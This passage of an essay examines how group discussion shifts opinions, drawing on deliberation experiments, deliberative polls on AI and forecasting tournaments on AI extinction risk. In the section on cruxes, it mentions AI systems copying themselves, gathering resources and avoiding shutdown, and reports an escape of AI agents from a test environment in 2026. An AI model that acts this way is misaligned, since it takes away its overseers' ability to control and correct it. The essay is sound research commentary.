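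Politeness doesn't explain the result, because people who had merely gone along with their neighbours in conversation could have returned to their old answers in the second questionnaire. In a follow-up article, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) stress that even the anonymous statements became more extreme and more uniform. A closed session could therefore pass the second question of the test, whether participants still hold the view in anonymous answers afterwards, even if the convergence it produced was artificial. In Colorado, only the third question, about a group with the opposite leaning, would have revealed the problem.

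Ten groups from two unusually lopsided cities are limited evidence for a general law, but the Colorado result fits many earlier experiments. In 1961 James Stoner found that groups chose riskier options in hypothetical dilemmas than their members had chosen alone. Psychologists thought that groups like risk until they found other dilemmas on which groups became more cautious. By the end of the decade, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had shown that discussion also made political attitudes more extreme. French students who already liked Charles de Gaulle liked him more after talking about him, and their mild dislike of Americans grew stronger.

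### Why like-minded groups move

Sunstein's explanation begins with the lopsided sample of arguments that members of a like-minded group hear. A lopsided sample sounds inevitable, but it depends on what people choose to say. Suppose there are ten good arguments that AI is very dangerous and ten good arguments that it isn't. Each of six worried experts knows four of the alarming arguments and two of the reassuring ones, picked at random. If they all say everything they know, the group will hear on average

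10 × (1 − 0.6⁶) ≈ 9.5 alarming arguments and 10 × (1 − 0.8⁶) ≈ 7.4 reassuring ones.

Each expert arrives with twice as many alarming arguments as reassuring ones and leaves with only about 1.3 times as many. The discussion makes her information more balanced, even though everyone in the room is worried. But if the six mention only the alarming arguments, because these seem more relevant or because nobody wants to sound complacent, each expert leaves with about 9.5 alarming arguments and the same two reassuring ones, a ratio of nearly five to one. The harm comes from the arguments that people know but don't mention, so a moderator could prevent much of it by asking everyone for the best case against their own view.

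Social comparison is a second explanation. People like to see themselves as at least as committed to the group's values as those around them. An expert who thought her estimate of 10% made her unusually worried may learn that her colleagues say 20%. She may then raise her estimate to remain one of the worried ones, even though she has heard no new evidence about AI.

Agreement can also make people more confident, and confident people give more extreme answers. Someone who is unsure of her reasoning may stay near the middle of a scale to be safe. When five others tell her they reached the same conclusion, she feels able to move toward one end. Their agreement would justify that move if they had reasoned independently, but much less so if they had all read the same three essays.

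Psychologists have separated these explanations by removing one part of a discussion at a time. People still shift when experimenters tell them what others in the group chose but not why, which supports social comparison. People also shift when they hear arguments without learning which positions the others hold. Daniel Isenberg reviewed these experiments in 1986 and concluded that both processes occur and that arguments usually have the larger effect. In experiments that Robert Baron and colleagues published in 1996, people who learned that others shared their opinion became more confident and more extreme.

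If arguments cause most of the shift in a like-minded group's views, its members are mostly being persuaded rather than conforming, and they cannot tell from the discussion itself that the arguments they heard were one-sided.

Evidence from mock juries complicates this. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 juries made up of over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. The juries systematically awarded more than their median member had wanted before they talked. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that it is easier to argue for higher damages than for lower ones.

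Arguments about AI could be asymmetric in the same way. A story about a machine that deceives its makers is vivid, while the case against it may be a list of practical obstacles. In other settings, whoever sounds calm and sensible may have the advantage. Either way, a worried group and an unworried one could move in the same direction, and anyone applying the third question of the test would wrongly credit the evidence. Groups that move apart after the same briefing can't all be following the evidence, so a "no" to that question is more informative than a "yes", which may reflect a good argument or just an easily told one.

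### America in One Room

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had time and good information. The organisers first survey a random sample of the population. They then send the participants a briefing, checked by advisers with opposing views, that gives the arguments for and against each proposal. Participants spend several days alternating between small groups with trained moderators and sessions where they question a panel of experts who disagree. Nobody votes or raises a hand. At the end, everyone fills in the original questionnaire again in confidence.

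In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe the best-known example. Over a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019, 526 registered voters discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without taking part. On 26 of the proposals, Democrats and Republicans began on opposite sides, with at least 15% of each party at its own end of a scale from 0 to 10. If talking about politics always drove people to extremes, it should have done so in these discussions.

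On most of the immigration and environment proposals in this category, the parties instead moved closer together. The table gives six examples, on a scale from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 10 ("strongly favor").

| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettle fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | narrowed by 1.42 |
| Continue DACA, which protects people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | narrowed by 0.96 |
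| More visas for low-skilled workers | 7.28 → 8.17 | 4.52 → 6.38 | narrowed by 0.97 |
| Require zero-emission cars, trucks and buses | 6.90 → 6.09 | 3.25 → 3.15 | narrowed by 0.72 |
| A Green New Deal | 8.10 → 7.94 | 3.50 → 2.96 | widened by 0.39 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.90 → 3.21 | 7.00 → 6.47 | widened by 0.19 |

Neither increase in the gap was statistically significant. The control group's answers barely changed, so the news that month can't account for the shifts. A control group is especially important for participants who started at 0 or 10, because their answers could move in only one direction. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 averaged 6.49 afterwards, but some of them would have moved down anyway.

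The table also shows that Democrats moved further towards their own end of the scale on refugees, visas and DACA, and that the gap closed because Republicans moved even more in the same direction. The term "depolarization" obscures this, since it can suggest that the parties met halfway. Their averages moved in the same direction on 10 of the 11 immigration and environment proposals that had divided them most, although some of those changes were too small to be meaningful.

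This is close to the evidence needed to answer the third question of the test. People with opposite leanings heard the same evidence and moved the same way, whereas in Colorado they moved apart. But Democrats and Republicans sat in the same rooms, so they could influence one another as well as respond to the evidence. A stricter test would give Democrats and Republicans the same briefing in separate rooms.

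Participants' new views seem not to have lasted very well. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed participants and controls about a year later and found significant differences in how the two groups intended to vote. But PolicyEd, a teaching site run by Stanford's Hoover Institution, asks students why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". A year of presidential campaigning could reverse even a well-founded change of mind, so the return to old views doesn't prove that the original changes were shallow. Still, a questionnaire given on the last afternoon, after participants have spent days together, is likely to overstate how much their beliefs have changed.

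### More than 2,000 chances to polarize

There is also evidence from 21 deliberative polls, which is useful because a single weekend might have been unusual. Most of the polls were in Britain and the United States, and the others were in places including Australia, Bulgaria and China. They involved 5,736 people in 372 small groups. Counting each group's discussion of each issue separately gives 2,601 cases in which a group could have become more extreme.

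One can measure this on a scale from 0 to 1 with

P = S × (average after − average before),

where S is +1 if the group started above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has moved towards the nearer extreme, so P is +0.1. If it goes from 0.6 to 0.5, P is −0.1. Across the 2,601 cases the average was −0.022, a very slight move towards the middle. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45% of cases.

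Opinions within the groups became more alike in only about 60% of cases, and the average convergence was tiny. The groups didn't generally adopt the views of their male, richer or better educated members. Individual participants still changed their opinions, moving by an average of about a fifth of the scale on each issue.

In these polls, groups became more extreme about as often as they became less extreme, which is good evidence that discussion doesn't inevitably polarize people. It is weaker evidence that discussion makes them wiser, because the split would also be about even if people changed their answers for no particular reason. The people who analysed the polls also run them, and they are too generous in taking the even split as a sign that participants were weighing the arguments.

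Other kinds of discussion have had much more mixed results. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarization that found increases in polarization about as often as decreases.

### Deliberative polls about AI

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has applied the method to AI several times. In 2023 it worked with Meta on a multinational poll about generative AI. As with the other polls, an advisory committee vetted the briefing, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024). The lab's list of *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* also includes a Taiwanese poll on using AI to protect the integrity of information.

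In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about things like jobs and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 people (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). A month later, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they became more open to risky uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. In the latest report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026), 319 Americans discussed AI wearables, while a control group only answered the surveys.

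None of these polls was about extinction, and their participants weren't AI experts. But the polls help distinguish conformity from reconsideration, which is hard because both can bring a group's views closer together.

Goyal and colleagues look at whether people keep their places relative to one another. Suppose four people rate a proposal 1, 3, 7 and 9 before a discussion. If they all move halfway towards the average, they finish at 3, 4, 6 and 7, in the same order. The group could also end up with those four scores if the person at 1 moved to 4, the one at 3 to 6, the one at 7 to 3, and the one at 9 to 7. The spread shrinks by the same amount in both cases, but in the second, one supporter and one sceptic have changed sides, which is hard to explain as everyone moving towards the average.

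Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures this by comparing every pair of people:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Four people make six pairs. When everyone drifts towards the average, all six keep their order and τ is 1. In the reshuffled version, four pairs keep their order and two reverse, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

In the 2023 poll on generative AI, τ was lower among participants in the discussions than among the controls on 93% of the opinion questions. In a 2022 poll on the metaverse, Meta's planned virtual world, it was lower on 97%. So discussion did more than move everyone's opinions towards the average.

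That doesn't rule out conformity, because the participants talked in separate rooms of roughly 5 to 12 people. Someone who starts at 5 in a sceptical room might drop to 3, while someone who starts at 4 in an enthusiastic room might rise to 7. Their order would reverse even though both were only following the people around them. Comparing people within the same room would better distinguish conformity from persuasion.

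The control groups read no briefing and joined no discussion, but their opinions still moved closer together between the two surveys. Apparently, people think again after answering a question once, or they answer more carefully the second time. Those who took part in the discussions converged on some issues and moved apart on others. The control groups' result matters for almost every study of this kind, because if participants in a closed session agree more afterwards than they did before, some of that increase might have happened without the session.

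Goyal and colleagues also used a language model to classify 6,232 statements from a 2021 American poll. Groups moved towards the positions that members had supported aloud, and moved further when members gave reasons or examples. People who had not spoken on a topic moved too, though slightly less. Whether a statement contained new information made no comparable difference. This doesn't fit well with the argument-pool explanation, in which people should respond most to arguments they haven't heard before. Hearing someone defend a familiar view well might make listeners more confident in it. However, the data are observational, and listeners may already know a point that is new to the conversation, so this is only weak evidence against the argument-pool explanation.

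### Which features matter

The Colorado experiment and the deliberative polls differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference produced the opposite results.

| | Colorado | America in One Room |
|---|---|---|
| Who talked to whom | Neighbours from one liberal or conservative city | A national random sample, assigned to groups at random |
| Sources of arguments | Mainly the participants themselves | Balanced briefings, opposing experts and fact-checkers |
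| Moderators | None steering the talk towards both sides | Trained to bring out arguments on both sides |
| Task | Try to agree on a group verdict | Reach an individual judgement |
| Time | About 15 minutes | A long weekend |

The mix of views in a group seems likely to affect how opinions change, because in a randomly assigned group somebody will usually know the arguments on the other side and want to make them. An experiment in Finland suggests that the rules of discussion also matter. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund (2019) put people into like-minded groups and gave only some of the groups rules for a fair discussion. Opinions tended to become more extreme in the groups that talked freely, and the rules reduced this tendency. This is encouraging for organisers of expert meetings, who often can't avoid inviting people who think alike.

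Researchers can also learn from chance differences between randomly formed groups. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) analyses a large event on US fiscal policy, where chance put more liberals at some tables and more conservatives at others. This let the researchers measure how a table's make-up affected the people sitting there, after allowing for random noise in their answers. They found persuasion, but not the pattern that group polarization predicts.

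Asking for a joint verdict probably made the Colorado groups more uniform. Someone who wants to finish the task has to stop objecting at some point, and may then find it uncomfortable to return to her old view on the questionnaire. Deliberative polls never ask for a verdict, and their moderators discourage people from announcing which policy they prefer. A participant can say that a policy would raise prices, and the group can discuss that claim, without her having to say that she opposes the policy. An AI meeting that opens by asking everyone for their probability of doom makes people announce a position at the start, and they then spend the day defending it.

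Fishkin and colleagues report that people who were given only the briefing in earlier deliberative polls changed their opinions little or not at all. Discussion seems necessary to change opinions, so organisers can't avoid the risk of conformity by replacing it with a balanced briefing.

Most of these features would be easy to copy at a closed session on AI risk. The organisers could draw names at random from a list of qualified people, have a sceptic and a worried researcher agree on the briefing, and collect individual estimates instead of drafting a joint statement. The random draw is the hardest to copy because people can decline, but the other steps don't depend on who attends.

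### Can the briefing steer the result?

Sceptics of deliberative polling reply that it replaces pressure from neighbours with pressure from organisers. A moderator can nod at one argument and hurry past another, and whoever writes the briefing decides which facts participants spend the weekend discussing.

The immigration results from Dallas are open to this objection. Both parties became more favourable to immigrants, which could be because the arguments on that side were better or because the briefing made them look better. The environment results make a simple left-wing tilt less likely, because support for zero-emission vehicles and the Green New Deal fell slightly in both parties. More than 90% of participants also strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, which rules out crude lobbying but not steering too skilful for them to notice.

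Stanford's online polls use an automated moderator, which removes one source of bias because it has no facial expressions for participants to interpret. The moderator gives each speaker up to 45 seconds and then calls on the next person in a visible queue. People still choose the agenda and write the briefing.

Another experiment provides some independent evidence that the arguments matter. People discussed questions from America in One Room and Meta's forums one-to-one with AI chatbots, with no group to conform to, and their opinions tended to shift in the same directions as those of the earlier participants. But the chatbots may share the briefing writers' outlook or have learned from the polls' published results, so they aren't a neutral check.

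Control of the agenda is harder to fix than control of the moderator. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, several of which sell AI agents, took part in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* in November 2025. Its guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Even a balanced discussion of those questions would not reveal whether people wanted companies to slow down. According to the Living Library, a technical paper by Malkin and Alnemr examines deliberative projects that technology companies commissioned, covering who set the projects' purpose and remit as well as their results.

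Balance is also harder to define for AI risk than for immigration. A briefing on refugee policy can give equal space to the positions of two large parties. A briefing on extinction might have to cover one expert who puts the risk at 0.1% and another who puts it at 50%, when AI Impacts' median of 5% is much closer to the lower figure. Giving both experts equal space could make participants think the field is evenly split, but dividing it in proportion to expert opinion would give the most worried researchers little chance to explain themselves. There is probably no neutral way to divide the space, but organisers who publish the briefing at least let readers judge the choice.

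### A talk about extinction at Harvard

The Harvard event mentioned earlier provides a rare before-and-after measurement of people who heard the case for AI extinction risk. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke there for about 13 minutes. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience then asked questions.

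In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares were able to match anonymous answers from before and after the event for 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but those who had heard less about the subject beforehand were more likely to.

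| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

So 60% of the newcomers moved up, and none of the self-described experts did. Two experts moved down, which is too few to show that the event made experts less worried. The difference between newcomers and experts is harder to attribute to chance. If the nine people who moved up had been picked at random from these 25 newcomers and experts, the chance that all nine would be newcomers would be about 1 in 400.

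Several explanations fit this difference. The experts may have already taken Soares's arguments into account, known good replies to them, or been too committed to their views to reconsider. Their starting estimates weren't much higher than the newcomers', so they still had room to raise them. Lindell's chapter on how deliberation changes opinions cites other studies in which people with less knowledge changed their minds more, so the Harvard audience was not unusual.

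The study has no control group, so nobody knows how the audience's answers would have changed without the talk. In Meta's forums, being asked twice was enough to make the control groups' answers converge, though convergence alone wouldn't raise an average by six points. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to skip the second. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

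The survey also asked about previous knowledge only after the event. People whom Soares had just persuaded might have underestimated how much they knew beforehand, while those he hadn't persuaded might have overestimated it. That would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and experts. Asking the question before the event would have avoided this problem.

The event's design was closer to Boulder's than to Dallas's, although the audience mostly listened. The attendees had chosen to come, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Kestin raised objections, but no second speaker made the opposing case at length. Some attendees may have learned something true, and some may have moved further in the direction they already leaned. The survey can't distinguish these two effects,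 because no equally sceptical audience heard the same talk.

The Harvard figures suggest that an overall average could mislead in a closed session that mixes specialists with newcomers. The average could rise almost entirely because newcomers are hearing the arguments for the first time, while the specialists' views stay the same. Organisers should report the two groups separately and ask participants beforehand how much they already know. A change of mind among the specialists would be more surprising, since even months of argument about extinction have changed experts' views very little.

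## Forecasters and AI experts who argued for months about extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people to argue for about four months over what might wipe out humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, whose forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. The institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, as it was called, partly to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

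### The 2022 tournament

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, which the organisers later combined into mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, each team read a summary of another team's reasoning. The initial private forecasts provide a baseline for measuring how views changed, which most closed meetings on AI lack.

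Because nobody in 2022 could check forecasts about 2100, the organisers offered bonuses for writing persuasive rationales and for accurately predicting what other participants would forecast. The second bonus was meant to reward understanding, since someone who understands a question well can predict what other careful people will conclude, but it also rewards people who just know what the group tends to think. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This may be because better judges worry less, or because low estimates were typical of the participants and people with typical views predict others well by assuming that everyone thinks as they do.

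Participants knew one another mainly as usernames. One recalled feeling no connection with the dozen or so "mostly anonymous usernames" on the team. As in the Delphi study, anonymity limited deference to famous colleagues, but it also gave people little reason to trust each other.

Few of the forecasters and experts changed their minds, even among the most active. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the median forecasts for AI, and the institute's announcement gives the medians for all causes combined. A "catastrophe" here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

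| By 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and 38 times as likely as an engineered pathogen. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics, so some of the disagreement probably wasn't about AI.

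The experts were an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The estimates may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. This institute's own research found the sharp drop, described earlier, in the public's estimates when people answered in the form "1 in X". One of its employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but the organisers had not tested that.

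Several participants blamed the comment-thread format for the lack of persuasion. One forecaster said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another kept wishing for calls to dig into people's assumptions. Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments for AI risk, and others suspected that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them.

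### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

To find out, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to identify why they disagreed and what evidence would settle the matter. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, whom the organisers expected to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI risk that funded the project, recommended many of them.

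The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, while the typical concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls. The sceptics also had a reading list on AI risk and three question sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind. They therefore got a more thorough account of the case for concern than the concerned participants got of the case against it.

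Both groups estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
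| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned group's median fell by a fifth, and the sceptical group's rose by a fifth. Because the concerned median started 250 times as high as the sceptical one, its fall made up almost all of the change in percentage points. It was still about 170 times as high at the end.

Even this small convergence had little to do with the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a public statement by leading figures, presumably the one-sentence statement of May 2023. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, a fifth had shifted some probability towards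 an AI takeover that falls short of existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. Without these written explanations, an observer would probably have attributed the fall from 25% to 20% to the eight weeks of debate with sceptics.

The participants mostly understood each other. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for the other side's position, and these lists largely matched the other side's own. However, a reader pointed out in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, which was that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

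### What would change their minds

The organisers asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's forecast. A useful crux has to be uncertain as well as important, because an event that would transform someone's view is not much help if it almost certainly won't happen. The forecasts also have to be consistent with each other:

P(catastrophe) = P(crux) × P(catastrophe if the crux happens) + P(no crux) × P(catastrophe if it doesn't).

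A participant might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and give a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will have tried to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happened, she would raise her estimate to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower it to about 15.7% if it doesn't happen, since 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%. The same arithmetic limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

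Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of sceptic and concerned participant, learning the answer would shrink their disagreement by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

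The figure is so small largely because the sceptics gave the event only a 1% chance of occurring. The concerned group gave it 25%. If it did occur, the sceptics' median estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%. The escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment in 2026 is at least close to the sort of demonstration the sceptics had said would change their estimates. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether it has.

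Participants might not change their minds in the way they predicted. The concerned group expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several of them later lowered theirs because of political attention to AI. Such forecasts can also change a lot with an hour's thought. Participants first spent about ten minutes considering how they would react if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In that case, the concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, which was below their starting estimate, and individual answers included 6% and 90%. Such deaths might show that AI is dangerous, or they might frighten governments into controlling it in time.

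The table shows how four possible developments would affect each side's median estimate, with the estimate if the development doesn't occur in brackets.

| Development | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI that can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown by 2030 | 25% (23%) | 1% (0.1%) |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates by 2030 | 6% (32%) | 0.1% (0.1%) |
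| Superforecasters as a group become more worried by 2030 | 28% (17%) | 1% (0.02%) |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 | 26% (20%) | 0.5% (0.1%) |

Each side would pay close attention if its own experts changed their minds. The concerned group would become far less worried if most of a group of five alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, changed theirs, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly treating a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, though the pattern resembles conformity. Either way, evidence that reaches one side through its own experts may not reach the other.

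Participants disagreed about both how likely an economic boom was and what it would mean for AI risk. The concerned group's median chance of such a boom by 2070 was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave it a lower chance than every concerned participant did. Across both groups, ten people thought a boom would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took a boom as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way, so they wouldn't necessarily agree about the risk even after a boom happened.

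Both groups also forecast whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median probability was 10% in the concerned group and, oddly, 20% among the sceptics. AI seems to have done so with its mathematical breakthroughs in 2026, but neither group had expected this to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophe much.

### Where the two groups agreed

The disagreement shrank when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters: extinction, the death of half of humanity, or a collapse in human well-being because of AI. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. They differed more on timing, with the concerned group giving a 35% chance of such a disaster before 2100 and the sceptics giving 7.6%, because the sceptics thought it more likely to come in later centuries.

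Adding these disasters to the list reduced the gap between the two groups' estimates for this century from a factor of about 170 to less than five. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

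At a closed meeting, these 22 people could truthfully have endorsed a statement that AI may well do terrible harm to humanity in the long run, while also reporting deep disagreement about extinction this century. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies, because both risks were far too high. An organiser who asked only about policy might not have learned that their probabilities differed.

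The definition of catastrophe may also have hidden some of the concern about AI. One reader who expected AI to take over thought it would probably leave the economy growing and a fair number of people alive. He estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes he had in mind. People like him could agree that AI would take over and still give different answers to a questionnaire about extinction.

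### Why they stayed apart

Low engagement was a reasonable explanation for the tournament's results, but it is a much weaker one for this project, in which the sceptics each spent about 80 hours. The participants never met in person, and the concerned group spent much less time on the project. Still, this much exposure to the arguments moved the sceptics' median by only 0.02 percentage points, which is evidence against the view that they just needed to hear them.

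Different starting assumptions explain more of the disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they thought extinction would require a long chain of unlikely steps. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after more intelligent humans arrived, and they thought survival would require a long chain of successes. These assumptions can lead to very different estimates from the same numbers. If there are four independent safeguards, each with a 20% chance of failing, someone who thinks all four must fail before humanity dies would put the risk of extinction at 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, while someone who thinks one failure is enough would put it at 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

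Sharing evidence may not bring such people closer together. Suppose a worried expert puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 25%, and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. Both accept that a new experimental result is twice as likely if AI will destroy humanity as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each should double their odds. The expert's odds go from 1:3 to 2:3, which is a probability of 40%, and the sceptic's probability goes from 0.1% to about 0.2%. The gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 40, even though they agree about the experiment. To bring the sceptic up to 25%, the result would have to be about 333 times as likely if AI will destroy humanity as if it won't.

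*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that seems to rule out lasting disagreement. If rational people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge among them, those estimates must be the same. The theorem does not apply to people who start from different probabilities or who doubt that the other side reasons well, and both seem to have been true here. Most participants were satisfied with the other group, but three of the 11 concerned participants and one sceptic were not. The answers about whose change of mind would matter show distrust even among people who got on.

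Identity may have hardened these positions, since the organisers had sorted people into named camps. One tournament participant wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". A superforecaster who had worked on the tournament argued that the worried experts had more at stake, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right. A critic could equally argue that superforecasters have a reputation for level-headedness to protect. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics were more punctual and spent longer on each question, which may reflect differences in personality, but nobody tested for this.

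The distant deadline matters too, because none of the participants will learn how accurate their forecasts for 2100 were in time to use that information. People who face no consequences for being wrong have less reason to give up a view they like.

The institute's choice of participants also made convergence unlikely. It picked sceptics whose estimates had stayed below 1% through the tournament, so they had already heard some of the opposing case and rejected it. Their stubbornness is therefore weaker evidence about superforecasters in general than it seems. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics replied that the result was still informative, because the sceptics could have started with low estimates, found flaws in their reasoning and raised their estimates by a few percentage points.

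Such stubbornness also appears in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify either way. Many of the scholars had run new studies together, whereas the AI participants mostly had only each other's arguments.

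Unlike the Colorado experiment, neither of the institute's projects asked participants to try to reach a joint verdict. Participants in the AI project could talk to someone for two months and then enter whatever number they liked under an alias. Their lasting disagreement shows that discussion doesn't always make people's views converge, but we can't tell from it what the same 22 people would have done if they had needed to sign a joint statement by a deadline.

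The two groups heard each other out but neither converged nor polarized, and their medians moved only slightly towards each other. So if participants in a closed meeting that included committed sceptics reported after a day or two that they all now shared an estimate of extinction risk, the guest list or the wording would be a likelier explanation than persuasion.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

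The tournament also included questions that would resolve early, partly so that the organisers could see whose judgement deserved more trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the actual results on three standard language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

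| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for an Olympiad gold had been 2035, and the experts' had been 2030. The experts did better on all four questions, which supports their view of AI progress. Multiplying their advantages together gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of that view, but this greatly overstates the evidence because the four outcomes aren't independent. They all result from language models improving faster than expected.

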